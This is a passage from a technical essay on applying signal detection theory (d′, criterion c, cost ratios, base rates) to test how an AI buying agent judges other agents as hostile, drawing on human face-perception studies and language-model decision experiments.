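The 21 models with a crossing point on the scale responded to the sign of the evidence but not its size. The table shows the median share of "Yes" answers at each evidence score, where a positive score means using the tool would help.

| Evidence score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of "Yes" | .14 | .17 | .13 | .40 | .43 | .52 | .46 |

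The answers form two plateaus with a step between −1 and 0. No model said "Yes" reliably more often at +3 than at +1. Dong and colleagues compared an S-shaped curve with a simple step on questions left out of the fit, and the S-shaped curve predicted the answers reliably better for only 3 of the 21 models.

The position of the step is harder to interpret. All the questions at score 0 describe a tool that works in the right direction but slightly overshoots, which leaves the state no better than before. The correct answer is "No", but the models accepted these tools about as often as helpful ones. When the state was already normal, the median share of "Yes" was only .08, so the models weren't accepting every pointless action. Dong and colleagues say they can't tell from their questions whether the step's position reflects the models or the scoring rule. A hostility test can have the same problem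 if all its cases at x = 0 are of one kind, such as a supplier's agent that breaks a request by accident, so it should include several kinds of ambiguous case.

In 9 of the 21 models, the share of "Yes" never reached one half at any score, so only the fitted curve has a crossing point. Suppose an agent calls 15% of harmless cases hostile and 45% of hostile ones, however clear the case. A curve fitted to its answers at −2 and +2 crosses one half at about +2.5, although the agent still calls only 45% of the cases at +3 hostile. The crossing point correctly suggests that the agent is reluctant to say "hostile", but there is no score at which the agent starts calling most cases hostile. Dong and colleagues therefore use only the sign of τ and the ranking of models by τ. For such an agent, the two rates are more informative, and they give a d′ of 0.91 and a c of +0.58.

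Lapses distort the curve differently. A lapse is an answer that has nothing to do with the evidence, for example because the judge misread the question. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (2026) uses the standard way of allowing for them:

P = γ + (1 − γ − κ) × F(x)

F is the S-shaped curve, γ is the share of "hostile" answers that remains at the harmless end, and κ is the share of "harmless" answers that remains at the hostile end. An agent with a = 2 and τ = 0 that answers at random on 10% of cases has γ and κ both equal to .05. If the tester leaves out these two lapse terms and uses equal numbers of cases at all seven levels, the fitted slope is only about 1.25, so a few careless answers at the clear ends look like a large loss of sensitivity. If the agent instead says "harmless" on all of those 10%, the fitted crossing point also moves, to about +0.36.

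Lapse terms can also hide a bias. If the tester left γ and κ unconstrained, a fit to the median shares in the table would put the lower limit near .15, the upper limit near .47 and the crossing point of F between −1 and 0. The tester would then mistake the models' reluctance to say "Yes" for inattention on half of the helpful tools. A tester can prevent this by including some cases that nobody could misjudge, estimating the lapse rates from those, and capping them at a few percent.

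### Violent offenders and ambiguous faces

Psychologists have used photographs of faces to look for a shifted curve in people with a history of violence. They blend two expressions, such as fear and anger, in graded proportions and ask participants which one each face shows. The proportion of anger serves as the ambiguity scale.

*In your face* (Wegrzyn, Westphal and Kissler, 2017) tested 30 violent offenders and 15 men who had sexually abused children, all from a German prison, and 17 men from a local gym. Each man judged faces at eleven steps from pure fear to pure anger, 40 times per step, with no time limit. The researchers fitted a logistic curve with lapse terms to each man's answers. The violent offenders had lower thresholds than the gym members, meaning they began to answer "angry" at a smaller proportion of anger, but the difference was significant only for male faces. Their thresholds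 did not differ significantly from those of the men who had abused children. Across all participants, men who reported more aggression tended to have lower thresholds (a correlation of −.27).

This is evidence of a shifted crossing point, with two qualifications. Wegrzyn and colleagues define the threshold as the steepest point of the curve, which is the 50% point only if γ and κ are equal. They also didn't compare slopes, and they excluded four violent offenders and one gym member whose answers were at chance or nearly flat, then three more offenders whose answers no logistic curve fitted. They interpret the flat curves as a sign that these men weren't cooperating, but concede that some may have had real difficulty recognising expressions. The study therefore can't show whether violent offenders are also less sensitive.

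*Perception of emotional facial expressions in aggression and psychopathy* (Stein, Gehrer and colleagues, 2024) compared 65 imprisoned violent offenders with 60 men of similar age and reasoning ability. Each face appeared for half a second and blended two emotions, with one making up 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the mix. The offenders called an even blend of anger and happiness "angry" more often than the other men did, by 0.44 standard deviations. The groups did not differ on clearer blends of these emotions, or on any blend of anger and fear. In a separate task, both groups needed about the same intensity of expression to notice that a neutral face was becoming emotional.

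Stein and colleagues compared shares of answers and didn't fit curves, but their result is what a small shift in a steep curve would produce. Suppose a man calls 5% of faces angry at 30% anger, half at 50% and 95% at 70%. If his crossing point fell from 50% to 47% anger, he would call 61% of the faces at 50% angry, but only 8% of those at 30% and 97% of those at 70%. The study is much weaker evidence about slope because, for the main comparisons, Stein and colleagues averaged opposite blends, such as 30% and 70% anger. A shallower slope raises the share of "angry" answers at 30% and lowers it at 70%, so the two changes cancel in the average.

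The Dutch prison study by Kuin and colleagues, which found no clear evidence of a bias, has the same limitation. They showed each of fifteen faces three times, for 150 milliseconds, and estimated the crossing point by counting "happy" answers across all 45 trials. A shallower slope around the middle of the scale does not change that count.

Kuin and colleagues also describe *Generalized hostile interpretation bias regarding facial expressions* (Smeijers, Rinck and colleagues, 2017), which tested forensic psychiatric outpatients and found that the bias extended to ambiguous faces showing fear and disgust, regardless of the patients' intelligence or psychiatric diagnosis. More hostile readings of ambiguous faces could reflect a lower crossing point, or a shallower slope if the faces lay on the harmless side of the crossing point, as the cases at x = −2 do for agent C.

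The null result in the Netherlands doesn't contradict Stein and colleagues' finding. Kuin and colleagues calculated that their study could reliably detect only differences of slightly more than half a standard deviation or more, and the difference in the German study was 0.44 standard deviations. The violent offenders in the Dutch study did call the ambiguous faces in the middle of the scale angry slightly more often. The prison employees may be unusually alert to aggression, and the violent and non-violent prisoners scored about the same on the aggression questionnaires.

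The results for anger and fear are harder to reconcile. Wegrzyn and colleagues found a shift on these blends. So had Schönenberg and Jusyte (2014), who compared 55 violent offenders with matched controls in *Investigation of the hostile attribution bias toward ambiguous facial cues* and reported a bias only for blends that contained anger. Stein and colleagues found strong evidence against a group difference on the same kind of blend. They had almost four times as many controls as Wegrzyn and colleagues and matched the groups on reasoning ability, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Viewing time also differed. Chance could also have played a part in Wegrzyn and colleagues' result, since they found significant threshold differences for only one sex of face and one of two comparison groups.

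Most of these studies asked participants to name an emotion, so a participant who called a face angry did not necessarily think the person meant harm. *Effects of acute alcohol consumption on emotion recognition* points out that anger is a feeling, while hostility is a negative attitude toward others, and that people may also take disgusted or ambiguous faces for hostile ones.

Buades-Rotger, Smeijers and colleagues (2023), in *Aggressive and psychopathic traits*, measured expectations of harm more directly, in an online sample of mostly students. On each of 160 trials, participants saw one of two men with his hands behind his back and had to decide whether to shoot before he drew either a gun or a phone. One man drew a gun 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped several times without warning. In "high threat" blocks, participants lost points for mistakes. They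 learned the difference between the men only weakly. Under high threat, they shot 60% of the time when a gun was likely and 52% when it was unlikely.

The researchers fitted a learning model that estimated how strongly each person expected a gun and how uncertain that expectation was. Among the 188 people with complete data, more aggressive people had stronger expectations of a gun (standardised coefficient 0.72) and less certain ones (0.45), but only under high threat. On a response curve, a stronger expectation would resemble a lower crossing point, and a less certain one would resemble a shallower slope. The comparison is loose because the model describes how beliefs change from trial to trial, not how answers vary with the strength of the evidence.

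The same participants also judged whether faces showing anger, disgust, fear or happiness at five intensities were hostile. Those who answered "hostile" more often also made more hostile interpretations of short written situations (a correlation of .25), but they did not report significantly more aggression.

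## Changing the payoffs and the base rate

A response curve locates an agent's cut-off but doesn't show whether the cut-off is in the right place. Agent B, which catches 93% of hostile agents and accuses 31% of harmless ones, has a cut-off half a standard deviation below the midpoint. That is too low if a missed attack and a false accusation do equal harm, and about right if a missed attack does nearly three times as much. To test whether an agent takes such differences into account, a tester can keep the cases the same, change what the agent is told about the harm each kind of error does or the share of hostile agents, and measure how its judgments change.

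Changing the stakes does not change the evidence in the cases, so in theory the agent's criterion should shift while its sensitivity stays the same. The theory also gives the size of the shift.

### The best criterion for given costs

If the agent answers "harmless", it pays the cost of a miss whenever the other agent is hostile. If it answers "hostile", it pays the cost of a false alarm whenever the other agent is harmless. Its expected loss is therefore lowest if it answers "hostile" whenever, given the evidence,

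P(hostile) × cost of a miss > P(harmless) × cost of a false alarm

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the other agent is hostile equal the likelihood ratio of the evidence times the odds before any evidence, which depend on the base rate (the share of hostile agents among those met). The agent should answer "hostile" when the likelihood ratio exceeds a value called β:

ln β = ln[P(harmless) / P(hostile)] + ln[cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

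The probabilities in this formula are the base rates. If the two evidence curves are normal and equally wide, the log-likelihood ratio is zero at the midpoint and rises by d′ for every standard deviation above it. The best criterion is therefore

c = ln β / d′

Suppose hostile and harmless agents are equally common and a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. Then ln β = ln 1 + ln(1/4) = −1.39. The table gives the best criterion at this 4:1 ratio for two levels of sensitivity and three base rates.

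| d′ | Share of hostile agents | Best c | H | FA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | −0.69 | .95 | .38 |
| 1 | 50% | −1.39 | .97 | .81 |
| 2 | 20% | 0 | .84 | .16 |
| 2 | 10% | +0.41 | .72 | .08 |
| 1 | 10% | +0.81 | .38 | .09 |

The agent in the top row makes the best possible use of its evidence, even though it accuses 38% of harmless agents. An agent with a d′ of 1 should accuse 81% of them, because its evidence that an agent is harmless is rarely strong enough to justify risking a miss, which costs four times as much as a false alarm. Its average loss per case is 0.47 times the cost of a false alarm, barely better than the 0.50 it would lose by accusing everyone. Training this agent to use a neutral cut-off would lower its false-alarm rate to 31% but raise its average loss to 0.77.

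The base rate can reverse the direction of the best bias. At this cost ratio, the best criterion is neutral when a fifth of the agents are hostile and positive when fewer are. So a buying agent that meets mostly honest suppliers should be slow to say "hostile", even if misses are much worse than false alarms.

A tester can also use the formula in reverse to infer an agent's implied payoffs from its d′ and c. With equal base rates, an agent behaves as if a miss were e^(−c × d′) times as bad as a false alarm. For agent B, that is e^1 ≈ 2.7. In Barkett and colleagues' test on hotel reviews, GPT-4.1 had a d′ of 1.27 and a c of 1.25 when the prompt stated that half the texts were deceptive. It behaved as if a false accusation were nearly five times as bad as a missed lie, unless it was biased toward the word "truthful" itself.

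The same rule works on a scale of probabilities. The agent should answer "hostile" when the probability of hostility, given the evidence and the base rate, exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

This threshold is 20% when a miss costs four times as much, and about 9% when it costs ten times as much.

Some cases have too few levels of evidence for this test. In the five-round game, a partner's record can take only six values, and a record with one defection has a log-likelihood ratio of −2.45. The ideal observer therefore keeps its rule of judging a partner hostile after two or more defections unless the penalty for a miss is at least 11.6 times the penalty for a false alarm. A stated ratio of four would not change even a perfect judge's answers. Calculating the ideal observer's answers for each planned ratio before the test would reveal this problem.

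### Points for shooting

Psychologists have long used explicit payoffs in tests of threat perception. Correll, Park and colleagues (2002), in *The Police Officer's Dilemma*, had people play a video game in which men held either a gun or a harmless object such as a phone. Players earned 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for not shooting an unarmed one. They lost 40 points for failing to shoot an armed man and 20 for shooting an unarmed one.

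When a payoff scheme has rewards as well as penalties, the loss from an error is the correct answer's points minus the error's points. A miss here lost a player 10 − (−40) = 50 points and a false alarm 5 − (−20) = 25. Half the men were armed, so the optimal ln β was ln(25/50) = −0.69. A player with a d′ of 2 should therefore have leaned toward shooting, with a c of about −0.35.

When a tight time limit forced players into errors, they used a lower criterion for Black men than for white men and told armed from unarmed men about equally well in both groups. The payoffs and the share of armed men were the same for both groups, so the rules gave no reason to use different criteria. This comparison is safer than comparing players' criterion with −0.35 because it doesn't depend on how they valued the points. A tester could make the same kind of comparison by giving the buying agent one set of costs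 and measuring its criterion for, say, curt and polite suppliers' agents, provided that d′ and the base rate are the same for both.

### Reading the change

Suppose the tester states that half the other agents are hostile, first making misses and false alarms equally costly, then making misses four times as costly as false alarms. For an agent with a d′ of 2, the best criterion moves from 0 to −0.69. The table shows how the agent might actually answer.

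| What happens | c with equal costs | c with costly misses | H and FA with costly misses | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right shift from the right start | 0 | −0.69 | .95, .38 | The agent uses the stated costs, and its extra false alarms are correct |
| Right shift from an offset start | −0.50 | −1.19 | .99, .58 | It uses the costs but has a constant lean toward "hostile" |
| Shift too small | 0 | −0.20 | .88, .21 | It underuses the costs |
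| Shift too large | 0 | −1.50 | .99, .69 | It overreacts to the costs |
| No shift | −0.50 | −0.50 | .93, .31 | Its cut-off doesn't depend on the stated costs |
| d′ falls from 2 to 1 | 0 | −0.69 | .88, .58 | The costs changed how well it tells the cases apart |

A constant lean has several possible sources. The agent may prefer the word "hostile", which the tester can check by reversing the question. It may also have kept its own estimate of how common hostile agents are. An agent that ignores costs needs a different remedy, since better instructions about costs can help only an agent that responds to them.

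In the bottom row, the criterion c happens to be −0.69, but the best c for a d′ of 1 is −1.39. This agent has lost sensitivity and moved its criterion too little. A tester who looked only at c would conclude that the agent had responded perfectly.

By testing several cost ratios, the tester can separate an agent's constant lean from its response to costs. The tester plots c × d′ against the optimal ln β for each ratio. A perfect judge's points lie on a line through the origin with a slope of 1. The slope of the agent's line measures how fully it adjusts to the costs, and the line's height at ln β = 0 measures its constant lean. For example, if c × d′ is −1.0 with equal costs and −1.7 when misses are four times as costly, the agent leans toward "hostile" throughout and makes about half the adjustment it should.

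The test detects a shift in the criterion much more easily than a change in sensitivity. For the perfect judge, with 200 hostile and 200 harmless cases under each cost statement, the standard error is about 0.12 for the change in c and 0.23 for the change in d′. Unless the tester resamples the same cases together, a drop in d′ of 0.4 would often go unnoticed, so the tester should report the interval for the change in d′.

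The tester can tell the agent a new base rate without changing the mixture of cases, because the hit rate is calculated only from hostile cases and the false-alarm rate only from non-hostile ones. Keeping the same cases also avoids introducing new ones that happen to be harder.

### Whether sensitivity stays the same

Two studies of language models, neither about hostility, measured sensitivity and the criterion while changing something that should affect only the criterion. Laubrock asked open-weight models whether a person or an AI had written each text, and added a sentence giving the share of AI texts as 20%, 50% or 80%. Going from 20% to 80% moved the criterion, c, toward "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons, which covered different models, versions, text collections and answer orders. In the other 24, c did not change because the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share.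 The average change across all 72 was 1.19.

Sensitivity (d′) changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction. That is small compared with the shift in c, but the interval for the change excluded zero in 28 of the 72 comparisons. In the 14 comparisons where the models' answers varied enough for c to move freely, c shifted reliably in all 14 and d′ in three. Swapping the order of the answer options had a similar effect, changing c by 0.78 and d′ by 0.16 on average. Merely adding the base-rate sentence moved c by 0.42. A baseline prompt should therefore also state a base rate, or the tester will mistake the effect of the extra sentence for the effect of the number in it.

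Gupta and Tanwisuth's study of refusals changed the system prompt instead of stating numbers, using eight kinds of prompt at three levels of detail. The kind of prompt explained 29% of the variation in c that remained after allowing for model and level of detail, and 8% of the corresponding variation in d′. Average c fell from 0.51 with vague prompts to 0.44 with explicit conditions for refusing, and to 0.36 when the prompt added a default for uncertain cases. Average d′ stayed nearly constant, at 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41.

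Comparing 29% with 8% somewhat exaggerates the difference, because estimates of c are half as noisy as estimates of d′. The gap in c between refusal and answering prompts (0.25) is close to the gap in d′ between prompts that stressed answering and prompts that stressed evidence (0.21). However, a shift of 0.25 in c moves both z(H) and z(FA) by 0.25, while a shift of 0.21 in d′ moves each by only about 0.1, so the criterion did change more.

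The three frontier models had only 28 to 30 requests each. Even if half of those requests were unsafe, the standard error of c for one prompt would be about 0.3, which is larger than the shift in question. The prompts also included no costs, so there is no benchmark for how far c should have moved. At a d′ of about 2.4, a shift of 0.25 in c corresponds to changing the cost ratio by a factor of 1.8.

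### How far the cut-off moves

Measuring how much a model's decisions respond to payoffs requires stating the payoffs as numbers. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) did this for medical triage. They gave written medical cases to six models, each at three levels of reasoning. In one query, the model estimated the probability that the patient needed emergency care, and the prompt mentioned no costs. In separate queries, it decided whether the patient should go to the emergency department. One version of the decision query stated no priorities, and seven stated the relative cost of a missed emergency and an unnecessary visit, from 1:100 to 100:1.

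They estimated the probability at which the model started sending patients to the emergency department from each set of decisions, and converted it into a cost ratio. The GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratios closely over most of the range when they reasoned before answering. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adjusted their thresholds in the right direction but too little, especially at the extremes. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely adjusted theirs when reasoning was off or minimal. A ratio of 100:1 puts the threshold at 1%, and models may not estimate probabilities that finely, which could explain part of the weak response at the extremes.

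Because this method compares a model's decisions with its own probabilities, it needs no correct answers. A tester could apply it to the buying agent's real message logs, where nobody knows which suppliers' agents were hostile. But it measures only the agent's cut-off on its own probability scale. An agent that accuses any supplier it considers more than 50% likely to be hostile appears to weigh both errors equally. If it gives a 60% chance of hostility to suppliers that are hostile only 20% of the time, though, it will accuse far too many. Yamin and colleagues found that most of their models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning they did not match how often patients needed emergency care.

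Yamin and colleagues also used the method to explain why ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, had caught only 48% of emergencies in an earlier test while sending about 10% of other patients to the emergency department. Those rates give a d′ of about 1.2 and a c of about 0.7. The models' own probabilities ranked patients very well, with AUCs of .95 to .99, so they attributed much of the failure to a conservative cut-off. That cannot be the whole explanation, because an AUC of .95 corresponds to a d′ of 2.3, and a judge with that sensitivity would catch about 85% of emergencies at a false-alarm rate of 10%. They acknowledge such a gap but couldn't rerun the service, which had changed since.

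Stated cost ratios of five or ten raised the share of emergencies caught by GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly ran the service, by roughly 50% without raising the rate of unnecessary referrals. A lower cut-off alone would have raised both rates, so the model must also have become better at separating emergencies from other cases. The main set contained 64 emergencies, but the researchers had made 16 versions of each written case, so there were only four distinct emergencies if every version kept its label. The estimates of the hit rate are therefore much less certain than they would be with 64 separate cases.

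*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) includes a task closer to a hostility judgment. It uses records of Werewolf games between language models, along with medical and scientific cases. For each of 500 Werewolf cases, Smolin and Wilder gave a model everything one innocent player could see and asked about another named player in 16 ways. Three questions asked how likely it was that this player was a werewolf, and 13 asked for a decision. Most of the decisions came in three forms with identical payoffs. For a threshold of 20%, for example, the prompt stated the threshold, made a miss four times as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that gained four points if the player was a werewolf and lost one otherwise.

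They then assumed that a model had one degree of belief, z, about each player, and that every answer depended on it:

ln[P(yes) / P(no)] = α + β × ln[z / (1 − z)]

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each question, and this β is unrelated to the cost benchmark. The decision threshold is the value of z at which the right side equals zero, so it corresponds to the crossing point on a response curve. For the most capable models, beliefs inferred from some answers predicted the others well. When two cases had different answers, the predictions ranked them correctly 80% to 95% of the time across the three kinds of case. Giving each case a second hidden number did not improve the predictions.

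This is good evidence that the stated payoffs moved the cut-off and left the ranking of players largely intact. GPT-5.6 Terra also came close to the stated thresholds. Weaker models such as Gemma 3 4B had different thresholds when the same payoffs were worded differently, and were often slower to act when the question was framed as a bet. All the ratios favoured accusing, from 2:1 to 19:1, so the results don't show whether the models would also become more reluctant to accuse when false accusations were penalised more heavily.

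About 48% of the players in question were werewolves, but the rules in the published example game list two werewolves among eight players. If a tester copied the design and calculated the benchmark from the 48%, a model that started from the rules would look too reluctant. Smolin and Wilder found, in two models, that about half the variation in probability estimates for the same case came from differences in the reasoning the model had written beforehand. Asking for the probability and the verdict in separate conversations therefore adds noise, because the model may have reasoned its way to different beliefs.

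For base rates, Laubrock measured the response in log-odds instead of the criterion c. Raising the stated share of hostile texts from 20% to 80% lowers the optimal ln β by ln 16 = 2.77 and raises an ideal observer's log-odds for every text by the same amount. The criterion would have been a poor unit because its optimal value is ln β / d′, which becomes very large when d′ is near zero, as it was for many models. A judge with a d′ of 0.2 should have a c of 6.9 at a stated share of 20% and −6.9 at 80%, which means giving the more common answer every time.

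The models responded too little before post-training (the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant), with average shifts between 0.18 and 1.40. Afterwards, five of the six shifted too much, by 3.67 to 10.93. The size of the shift also depended on wording. For the post-trained Gemma 3 4B, it fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the sentence named the share of human texts first. Post-trained models give more extreme log-odds in general, so part of the excess comes from that tendency rather than from greater reliance on the base rate.

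### Stated rules that models barely follow

Small models often ignore a stated threshold and respond to the wording around it. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions. The prompt stated a threshold, t. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer earned 0 and abstaining earned t points, so a model should have answered only if its chance of being right exceeded t.

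At a threshold of t = 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they abstained on 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made them abstain more, but their abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 without it. In one version, the models failed to apply the rule consistently on up to 40% of questions, for example by declining a question at a low threshold and answering it at a higher one.

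The models might ignore the threshold because they don't know how likely they are to be right. To test this, Moon put that probability in the prompt next to the threshold, so that a model only had to compare two numbers. The models scored 0.037 on a measure where 1 means following the rule perfectly and 0 means ignoring the threshold. Larger models do better on similar tests. Moon cites work by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

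The jump from 20% to 91% points to a risk in hostility tests. If only the high-cost prompt tells an agent to "report any suspicious supplier", the agent may report far more suppliers because the prompt names that reply, regardless of the stated costs. The tester has to keep the wording and answer options identical and change only the stated cost.

### Costs that change the probabilities

Large models may instead take the stated costs into account when they estimate the probability, although costs have no bearing on it. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) had four commercial models review 720 proposed code changes, half of which had failed automatic tests. Each model reported the probability that a change would fail and then accepted or rejected it. A failing change corresponds to a hostile agent, so rejecting one is a hit and accepting one is a miss.

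The researchers compared a prompt that weighted misses and false alarms equally with one that weighted a miss ten times as heavily and included the matching threshold of .091. The code and the other evidence were the same, so the reported probability should not have changed, but it moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average. It rose for some models and fell for others.

Much of this movement was random, since a model gives somewhat different numbers when it gets the same prompt twice. Once Kudum and colleagues subtracted the movement between identical prompts, only 2 to 7 points were left. This remainder was clearly above zero for three of the models, but the interval for DeepSeek-V4-Pro included zero. Mistral-medium-3.5 seems to have sometimes copied the threshold into its estimate. Mistral reported exactly the stated threshold as its probability in 37 of 80 cases where a second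 model had found nothing wrong with the code, and in none of the 80 matching cases with equal costs.

The models' decisions also got worse. For each pair of changes, one good and one bad, the loss was 1 if the model rejected both, 10 if it accepted both, and 0 if it got both right. Under the high-cost prompt, the models' average loss was between 1.4 and 3.7, worse than the loss of 1 from rejecting everything. When the researchers applied the same threshold in code to the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt, the loss was only 1.0 to 1.13. This rule accepted at most about 2% of the changes, so its lower loss isn't a sign of skilled judgment, but it does show that the high-cost prompt had made the probabilities less useful. The models did respond appropriately to the stated failure rate. When the prompt lowered it from 50% to 10%, the average reported risk fell by 9 to 24 points.

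The triage and Werewolf results don't directly contradict this. Yamin and colleagues obtained their triage probabilities from prompts that didn't mention costs, so costs could not affect them. Between 80% and 100% of the models' later decisions were consistent with applying a single threshold to those probabilities, but many of the patients were clearly emergencies or clearly not, and almost any threshold gives the same decision for them. Code review is harder, and Kudum and colleagues asked for the probability and the decision in one reply, after stating the threshold in the prompt. Any of these differences could explain why the costs affected the probability estimates in code review.

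Smaller models show the problem more plainly. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six models from the Gemma family (roughly 5 to 12 billion parameters) and the Qwen family (roughly 2 to 9 billion) on decisions in 20 fields, from finance to medicine. They recorded each model's probabilities first without payoffs, then alongside a decision with payoffs. The models changed their probabilities when payoffs appeared, and chose actions that didn't follow from the probabilities they had just stated.

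Their two measures keep these failures apart. Belief distortion is the average absolute difference between the probability with payoffs and the probability without. Decision error is the share of decisions that contradict the probability in the same reply. Belief distortion is above zero even for a model that payoffs don't affect, because its answers vary at random. If the reference probability is the average of five answers, the expected difference from randomness alone is

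√(2/π) × √(σ_C² + σ_A²/5)

where σ_C is the standard deviation of repeated answers with payoffs and σ_A that of repeated answers without. If both are 8 percentage points, the expected difference is 7 points, and only distortion above that level says anything about payoffs.

The researchers addressed these failures by training the models on their own payoff-free probabilities, each paired with the best action for that probability. This made the models' decisions much more consistent, and the improvement often carried over to fields and wordings not used in training. Because the training never used the true outcomes, it taught the models to apply costs, not to recognise the event better. The same method could therefore help an agent that understands hostile behaviour but misapplies costs, but not agent A, whose problem is weak evidence.

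### Applying the test to a buying agent

A sound version of the test gives the buying agent the same suppliers' messages under at least five cost ratios on both sides of neutral, for example 1:10, 1:4, 1:1, 4:1 and 10:1. Every prompt states the base rate and both costs, and only the numbers change between prompts. The tester runs the 1:1 prompt twice, because the difference between those runs shows how much d′ and c vary when the costs stay the same.

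The prompt should also define what the costs apply to. If it states only the cost of a false accusation, no criterion is correct, because ln β depends on both costs. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* tested this case by replacing one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. The correct reply is to name the missing cost and make no decision. A buying agent that confidently accuses a supplier in this condition must be using a cost that the prompt didn't give.

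The tester should collect a probability of hostility from a separate prompt that mentions no costs. If the agent's verdicts match the result of applying the right threshold to that probability at every cost ratio, instructions are enough to control its threshold. If the verdicts go wrong but the probability still ranks hostile agents above harmless ones, the owner can leave the costs out of the prompt and apply the threshold in ordinary code. Yamin and colleagues suggest choosing that threshold from a modest set of expert-reviewed cases, which also corrects for probabilities that are consistently too high or too low. The threshold needs rechecking whenever the model or the mix of suppliers changes.

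## Finding whether the shift lies in the evidence or in the report

Agent B's criterion of −0.5 could mean that B accuses on thin evidence, or that its cut-off is neutral but every agent it meets looks half a standard deviation more hostile to it than the behaviour warrants. Both explanations predict the same hit and false-alarm rates, which is the main objection to reading c as a measure of how a judge decides.

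Let λ be the judge's cut-off and k a constant amount of hostility that the judge adds to the evidence in every case. Before the addition, harmless agents average 0 and hostile agents average d′, both with a standard deviation of 1. Then

FA = Φ(k − λ)

H = Φ(d′ + k − λ)

where Φ gives the share of the standard bell curve below a point and so reverses z. The criterion is

c = λ − k − d′/2

All three formulas depend on the constant and the cut-off only through their difference, so adding 0.5 to the evidence has the same effect as lowering the cut-off by 0.5.

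| Possible description of agent B | k | λ | FA | H | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate evidence, low cut-off | 0 | 0.5 | .31 | .93 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Inflated evidence, neutral cut-off | 0.5 | 1 | .31 | .93 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Strongly inflated evidence, strict cut-off | 1 | 1.5 | .31 | .93 | 2 | −0.5 |

In the bottom row, B demands more evidence than a neutral judge would and still accuses 31% of harmless agents.

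An owner who only wants correct verdicts can ignore the difference, because raising the cut-off by 0.5 repairs all three versions of B. But an agent also uses its evidence for other tasks, so if the evidence is inflated, B would still overstate the danger when it wrote a summary for its owner or chose how firmly to reply to a supplier. The inflation might also affect only some suppliers, such as curt ones, and a cut-off that suited them would be too strict for the rest. Varying the payoffs can't distinguish the two explanations, since both predict the same constant lean at every cost ratio.

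### Illusions and deliberate bias

Witt, Taylor and colleagues, in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, demonstrate the problem with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer when the tails at its ends point outward and shorter when they point inward. They simulated ten observers who judged whether a line was long (7 cm) or short (5 cm). Perceived length varied randomly with a standard deviation of 1.2 cm, and each observer answered "long" whenever it exceeded 6 cm. The tails shifted perceived length by 13%, or about 0.8 cm at the cut-off. A shift of exactly 0.8 cm for both lines gives a d′ of 1.67 whichever way the tails point, and a c of −0.67 with outward tails and +0.67 with inward ones. The illusion therefore appears entirely in c, even though the observers always used the same cut-off. Simulated observers who saw the lines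 correctly but moved their cut-off produced similar values.

Witt and colleagues list several published studies in which researchers inferred a change in decisions from a change in c. In one, two objects move through each other on a screen, and people more often report a bounce if a sound plays as the objects meet. The sound changed c but not d′, so the experimenters concluded that it affected decisions and found no effect on perception. A perceptual effect would have produced the same results. Witt and colleagues also warn that tutorials describing c as a bias toward one response, including Stanislaw and Todorov's, are easy to misunderstand.

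They allow an exception for experiments in which the signal is either present or truly absent. A manipulation that changes only how the signal looks will then appear in d′, and they conclude that c reflects decisions alone. This isn't quite right when c is measured from the midpoint between the harmless and hostile averages. If training made hostile agents look 0.5 standard deviations more hostile to a neutral judge and left harmless agents alone, d′ would rise by 0.5, but c would also fall to −0.25 because the midpoint had moved. The distance from the harmless average to the cut-off, −z(FA), would stay the same, so a tester should check that too. The exception seldom applies to hostility, because harmless suppliers also send messages, and an agent that reads too much hostility into messages will probably do so for both kinds of supplier.

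People can also produce what looks like an illusion by changing their answers on purpose. Morgan, Dillenburger and colleagues (2011), in *Observers can voluntarily shift their psychometric functions without losing sensitivity*, showed three observers a row of three blurred patches and asked whether the middle one was above or below the line through the other two. In some sessions, they told the observers to give a particular answer whenever they were unsure. The observers' response curves moved sideways, but the slopes hardly changed. For one observer, the crossing point moved from −0.57 to +1.00 (in percent of the distance between patches), while the spread of the curve rose only from 2.11 to 2.29. In a second experiment, false feedback taught the observers an off-centre midpoint, and in four of five cases the curve shifted accordingly without a significant change in slope.

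Two of the three observers had co-written the paper, but that matters little when the task is to fake a bias. *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods*, a later discussion of this effect, reports that the guessing rule also changed answers to fairly clear cases, as the theory predicts when a cut-off moves. A steady slope therefore doesn't show whether agent D's low crossing point comes from its evidence or its cut-off.

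Some researchers separate changes in evidence from changes in reporting with a model in which evidence accumulates over time until it reaches a bound that triggers an answer. *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* applies such a model to people who had adapted to happy or sad faces. Changes in the evidence accounted for most of the shift in their response curves, and changes in the bounds for a smaller part. These accumulation models normally rely on response times. Response times have no clear counterpart in a language model that answers with one word, because it does the same amount of computation for an easy case as for a hard one of equal length.

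### Reversing what an answer means

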